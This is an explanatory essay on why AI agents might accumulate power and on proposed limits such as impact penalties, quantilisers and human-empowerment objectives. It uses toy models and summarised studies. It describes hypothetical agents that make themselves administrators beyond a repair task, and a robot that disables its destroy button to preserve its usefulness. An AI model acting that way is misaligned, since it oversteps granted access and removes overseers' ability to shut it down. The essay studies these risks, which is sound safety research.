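An agent that wants control for the sake of something else might eventually have enough of it. Aristotle made a similar claim about wealth in the *Politics*. A household acquires goods to live well, and he thought this purpose limits how much it needs, just as a craftsman's work limits the size and number of his tools. People who pursue money for its own sake have no such limit. Hobbes gave a reason to doubt that a purpose is enough to limit accumulation. In *Leviathan* he described a restless desire for power that ends only in death. He thought it arises partly because people who already live well can't be sure of keeping what they have without getting more.

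Aristotle also noticed that people may pursue the end itself without limit. He wrote that doctors don't aim at a fixed amount of health, but that health still limits the means they use. This is plausible for medicine, because a patient can take only so much of it. It isn't true for an agent that maximises paperclips, because another factory always lets it make more. A terminal goal therefore gives an agent a use for control, but only some terminal goals limit how much control it accumulates.

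### Ten periods of doubling or producing

The earlier example of a machine that makes either paperclips or copies of itself also makes it easy to compare goals. In each of ten periods, an agent that starts with a capacity of 1 can either double its capacity or produce as many units as it has capacity. If it doubles d times and then produces for the remaining periods, it makes

2ᵈ × (10 − d) units

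As before, an agent that wants as many units as possible makes 512, whether it doubles eight or nine times. An agent that needs only 20 units has to double twice, because doubling once would give it at most 18. A control-maximising agent doubles in all ten periods, ends with a capacity of 1,024 and makes nothing.

An agent with a discount factor, γ, below one half never doubles. If its capacity is c, doubling means giving up c units now for an extra c units in every later period. Those extra units are worth at most

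c × (γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = cγ/(1 − γ)

which is less than c whenever γ is below one half.

| What the agent wants | Periods spent doubling | Final capacity | Units made |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many units as possible | 8 or 9 | 256 or 512 | 512 |
| 20 units, with as little capacity as possible | 2 | 4 | 20 |
| Units, with γ below 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Units, with γ = 0.51 | 5 | 32 | 160 |
| Units, with γ = 0.6 | 7 | 128 | 384 |
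| Capacity | 10 | 1,024 | 0 |

The unlimited producer's goal does not restrain it for the first eight periods, and discounting restrains an agent only if it is steep enough. Even with a discount factor of 0.51, barely above the threshold, the agent spends half its time doubling.

The agent that needs 20 units stops at a capacity of 4 only because of the table's assumption that it prefers less capacity. Its goal is satiable, meaning that more resources add nothing once the agent has met it. But the agent could double its capacity nine times and still make 20 units in the last period. If it also wanted to finish early, it would double three times and finish in six periods instead of seven. A satiable goal removes the need for more capacity, but the agent still needs a reason not to acquire it, such as a drawback to having more.

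### Why a limited goal may not be enough

Bostrom argues that even an agent with a goal that can be fully met may keep gathering resources. In *Superintelligence* (2014) he imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least one paperclip. It can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it might use any amount of resources to check its work and make spares.

Suppose each unit in the ten-period example has a 50 per cent chance of being defective, and the agent can't tell which ones are. With two doublings it can make 32 units, and the chance that at least 20 of them work is about 11 per cent. With three it can make 56, and the chance rises to about 99 per cent. With four it can make 96, and the chance that fewer than 20 work is about one in a billion. Uncertainty therefore gives the agent a good reason to double four times instead of two, but almost no reason to double a fifth time.

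Bostrom's conclusion depends on the word "almost". If the agent gives up nothing it cares about to gain extra capacity, one chance in a billion is still a reason to get more. But it would stop at four if each doubling lowered the value of its result by even a millionth. Real attempts to gain control usually take time and risk discovery, so an agent with a modest goal would have reason to seize power for an extra check only if power were extraordinarily easy to get.

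Hobbes's argument applies even if every agent wants very little. Suppose two agents each need 20 units, and that after nine periods the one with more capacity can take everything the other has. Neither is safe if it stops at a capacity of 4, because the other could keep doubling. Each would double for as long as it thought the other might, although two doublings would give both what they want. In a case like this, protecting the agents from each other would limit their accumulation more than making their goals smaller.

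An agent that is unsure of its terminal goal also has reason to accumulate. Suppose it learns only after eight periods whether it has to make 20 units or 500. It can make 500 in the two remaining periods only if it has doubled its capacity in all eight, and it can still make 20 if it has. Even a small chance of the larger target is therefore enough reason to double every time, unless extra capacity has a drawback. Designers may want an agent to be unsure what people want, because it then has a reason to ask them, but the same uncertainty gives it a reason to acquire general-purpose means while it waits for an answer.

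### Penalising changes in what an agent can do

A goal may not limit accumulation by itself, so designers can add a limit. Attainable utility preservation penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) assumes that designers will sometimes give an agent the wrong reward and have to correct it. They don't know the right reward in advance, but an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will often still be able to pursue the right one.

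The designer chooses a set of extra goals and an action that serves as a baseline, such as doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes the penalty as the total change in how well the agent could do on the extra goals. With one common way of scaling it, the agent's new reward is

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)| / ΣQᵢ(s, a₀)

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the return the agent could get on extra goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The baseline action is a₀, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Like POWER, the penalty covers many possible goals, but it is used to discourage the agent from gaining power rather than to predict that it will.

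Suppose an agent has to repair a server, and doing nothing would leave it able to score 10, 10 and 20 on three extra goals. Repairing the server with its ordinary permissions earns a reward of 1 and changes the scores to 10, 11 and 20. Making itself an administrator first earns 1.2, because the repair is quicker, but changes the scores to 16, 18 and 26. The penalties before weighting are 1/40 = 0.025 and 20/40 = 0.5. With λ = 1, the ordinary repair is worth 0.975 and the administrator repair 0.7, so the agent chooses the ordinary repair. It makes itself an administrator if λ is below about 0.42, for example at λ = 0.1.

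The extra goals don't have to resemble what people want. Turner reports in his thesis that the method made agents in small grid worlds cautious and effective even when the extra goals were random. Nobody therefore has to list every dangerous kind of access. An administrator account, for example, helps with so many things that it should raise the scores on a wide range of goals.

Choosing λ is harder. If it is too low, the agent takes the access, and if it is too high, the agent may do nothing useful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* proposes adjusting λ while the agent works, using statistical methods that guarantee a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. Such a limit suits mistakes that people can notice and repair, but it offers less protection against an agent that needs only one mistake to lock people out.

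The penalty counts decreases in the agent's abilities as well as increases. This helps avoid giving the agent a reason to protect particular abilities, but it means that an agent that already has too much access loses reward by handing it back. The method also measures only the agent's own abilities, so an agent could make life much harder for people while its scores on the extra goals barely changed.

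### Choosing less than the best

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed quantilisers, which limit how hard an agent optimises. A quantiliser starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as the ones human administrators might use, ranks them by how well they serve the goal, and picks one at random from the top fraction. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely plans, and the highest-scoring one is to take over the whole network. A maximiser picks that plan every time. A quantiliser picks it one time in 100 if it draws from the top 10 per cent, and one time in 10 if it draws from the top 1 per cent.

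In general, drawing from the top fraction q can make a dangerous plan at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original range, so lowering q makes the agent more dangerous as well as more useful. The guarantee also depends on what the range contains. If ordinary administrators never take over networks, a quantiliser drawing on their actions won't either, but one drawing on records of hackers at work may do what hackers do. Risk also accumulates with repetition, so a one in 100 chance of a dangerous plan per decision becomes about a 63 per cent chance of at least one over 100 independent decisions.

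Designers can also shorten an agent's horizon or make it discount the future steeply, but the effect depends on the agent's opportunities. In the ten-period example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.4 never doubles its capacity. If it could triple its capacity each period instead, it would do so eight times and reach a capacity of 6,561. In general, the threshold for γ is one divided by the growth factor. A discount factor that worked in tests on a slow, well-guarded network might therefore fail on one where access spreads quickly.

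### Making people's control the goal

Other researchers accept that control is useful for most goals and try to make the AI seek it for people instead of for itself. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposed Assistance via Empowerment, which adds a weighted term for the person's empowerment to the AI's ordinary reward. The AI doesn't need to know what the person wants. In one illustration, a robot can open four doors for someone. One is too small for the person to use and two others lead to the same place, so the robot gains nothing by opening all four and opens just two usable doors that lead to different places.

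The researchers tested this in a grid world where heavy blocks trapped a simulated human, and an assistant could move the blocks. They compared an assistant that increased the human's empowerment with assistants that tried to infer the goal from the human's movements. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the human reached the goal.

| How the assistant worked | Human trapped in a corner | Human trapped in the centre |
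|---|---|---|
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 100% |
| Inferred the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Inferred the goal from every space on the grid | 90% | 50% |
| Increased the human's empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal by mistake. The human then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, and both stayed stuck. Empowerment avoided this but was slower. In the centre, the human needed an average of 4.8 steps with empowerment, compared with 2.57 with goal inference when the assistant chose between two candidates that included the right goal.

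Du and colleagues also tested the idea with people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. They estimated empowerment roughly, from how widely the craft's possible later states varied. The assistant learned to steady the craft, and people landed successfully more often. But when the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the assistant tended to override the player and hover, because a craft can still go in many directions until it lands.

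### The case for empowering humanity

In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, the LessWrong writer Jacob Cannell argues that if power helps with nearly every long-term goal, a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and can simply empower people. He expects errors in a model of human values to grow as those values change, whereas more power should remain useful whatever people come to want. On his account, a selfish AI and an altruistic one could be almost the same program, differing mainly in whose empowerment they maximised.

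Cannell concedes that it would be hard to tell an altruistic AI from a selfish one. Both would seek power for themselves at first, the altruistic AI because it could then do more for people, and their plans might not diverge until much later. He suggests testing AIs in simulated worlds, where the difference might show up sooner, and examining their internal workings.

A commenter on the post divides the proposal into three claims and doubts each of them. One is that an AI would learn a reliable concept of empowerment. The commenter has such a concept but has no idea how to spend a trillion dollars on empowering a pet turtle, and expects an AI's concept to fail in equally strange situations. Another is that training would make the AI want to empower people. A person who is upset by someone's helplessness may help them, avoid thinking about them, or stop caring about them, and it isn't clear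 how training would reliably lead to helping.

The remaining claim is that the result would be good. The commenter argues that such an AI would want people to gather resources without ever spending them, and to want this themselves. It might spend Monday gathering resources for someone to use from Tuesday onwards or making that person want power more, since both raise the person's later empowerment. Other commenters point out that people often choose to limit their own options, as when tourists board a submarine or protesters tie themselves to a tree.

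Cannell replies that an AI more capable than people would do better to create wealth for them than to change them. He sees much apparent spending as trading one kind of power for another, since money spent on friends buys social influence. He accepts that empowerment doesn't cover short-term pleasures, and suggests that the AI could learn those separately or discount the future as people do. He also thinks the spacecraft hovered because the horizon was too short. If the craft could run out of fuel and the pilot had years of life ahead, landing safely would preserve more options.

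The reply about the spacecraft is convincing, but a longer horizon makes the hoarding worse. In the ten-period example, an AI that maximised a person's capacity would want that person to double it ten times and never make the 20 units they needed. To know when they should stop doubling, the AI would need to know something about what they wanted, which the proposal was meant to avoid. Cannell's suggestion of learning short-term values separately brings that problem back, although he may be right that those values are easier to learn.

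### Empowering one person at another's expense

An AI that empowers its user may also take control away from someone else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, placed an assistant, a user and a bystander in 5 × 5 grid worlds with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants to increase the user's effective empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither objective included the bystander. They measured how much influence the bystander's actions had over the next three steps, and counted the layouts where it had less influence than it would have beside an assistant that acted at random.

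They tested four sets of abilities, with 100 layouts for each.

| What the assistant could do | Bystander lost control: assistant maximised the user's empowerment | Bystander lost control: assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

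The assistants did this in several ways. Some that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. In other layouts the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because the user had no reason to go there. Assistants that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user, probably because its movements got in the user's way. Assistants that used the empowerment calculation had less reason to freeze the bystander, because the calculation already assumed that it moved at random.

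The low figure of 27 per cent may make the empowerment objective look better than it is, because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so, which lowers the baseline. Even so, the large gap between the two columns in the last row shows that the assistant's objective mattered a great deal when its abilities were the same.

Yang and colleagues also tried an objective that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original empowerment assistant had taken control from the bystander, the new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. With many bystanders, the designers would have to decide how much weight to give each person, and the assistant would have to know what each of them could do.

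### Protecting everyone's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed an objective that covers everyone from the start. They measure a person's power by the goals that person could achieve:

W = log₂ Σ V(g)²

where V(g) is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they had it. Someone who can reliably achieve any one of four goals has 2 bits of power. If each attempt worked only half the time, the sum would be 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the person would have 0 bits. The measure therefore favours reliable options over a large number of uncertain ones. It also allows for human mistakes, so an AI using it wouldn't offer someone more options than they could handle.

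The AI's objective combines people's power by adding up 2^(−ξW) over everyone, where W is a person's power in bits, and the AI tries to keep the total small. A person with little power adds a lot to the total, and a higher ξ makes the AI protect such people more strongly. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each give a total of 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If one of them loses that bit, that person's term rises to 1, and because the other person's term is always above zero, no gain for the other could bring the total back down to 1.

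That protection weakens as the group grows. With three people, the starting total is 1.5. If one loses their last bit and the other two rise above 2 bits each, the total falls below 1.5, and the AI should accept the trade. Heitzig and Potham (2026) prove in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that k other people's gains can't outweigh one person's last choice if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. For a million other people, ξ would have to be about 20. The 2025 experiment used ξ = 1, which was enough because it had only one person.

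In that experiment, a locked door stood between a simulated human and a green square. The robot didn't know that the human wanted to reach the square, and it counted every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that an AI can help a person without knowing their goal, though opening a door is an easy case because it adds options and takes none away.

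The 2026 paper reports no experiments, but works out what such a robot should do in several simple situations. Suppose a person chooses wrongly 10 per cent of the time and discounts each step by a factor of 0.99. Under the paper's formula, the person's discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so the robot should ask once and then obey. An AI that maximised standard empowerment would have no reason to ask, because that measure does not account for human mistakes.

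Making human control the terminal goal can give a robot a reason to take one important kind of control away from people, the ability to switch it off. Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can enable or disable a pause button and a destroy button. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless people seem too likely to use either button or would lose too much power without its help. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because destroying the robot would permanently remove the power its help gives people.

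The goal also sets no level at which people have enough power. In the 2025 design, the robot chooses between actions based on the ratio of their expected long-term scores. With the experiment's settings, it is 2⁵ = 32 times as likely to choose an action that halves the expected shortfall in human power as one that leaves it unchanged, whether people start with a little power or a lot. Heitzig and Potham avoided full maximisation because their measure might miss something important about power. But they expect that a robot doing research for people might gain more power than those people, because it could use findings that nobody else understood. They consider it debatable whether that would be a problem if people's power was growing too. If the robot had more power, people would depend on it keeping the goal they gave it.
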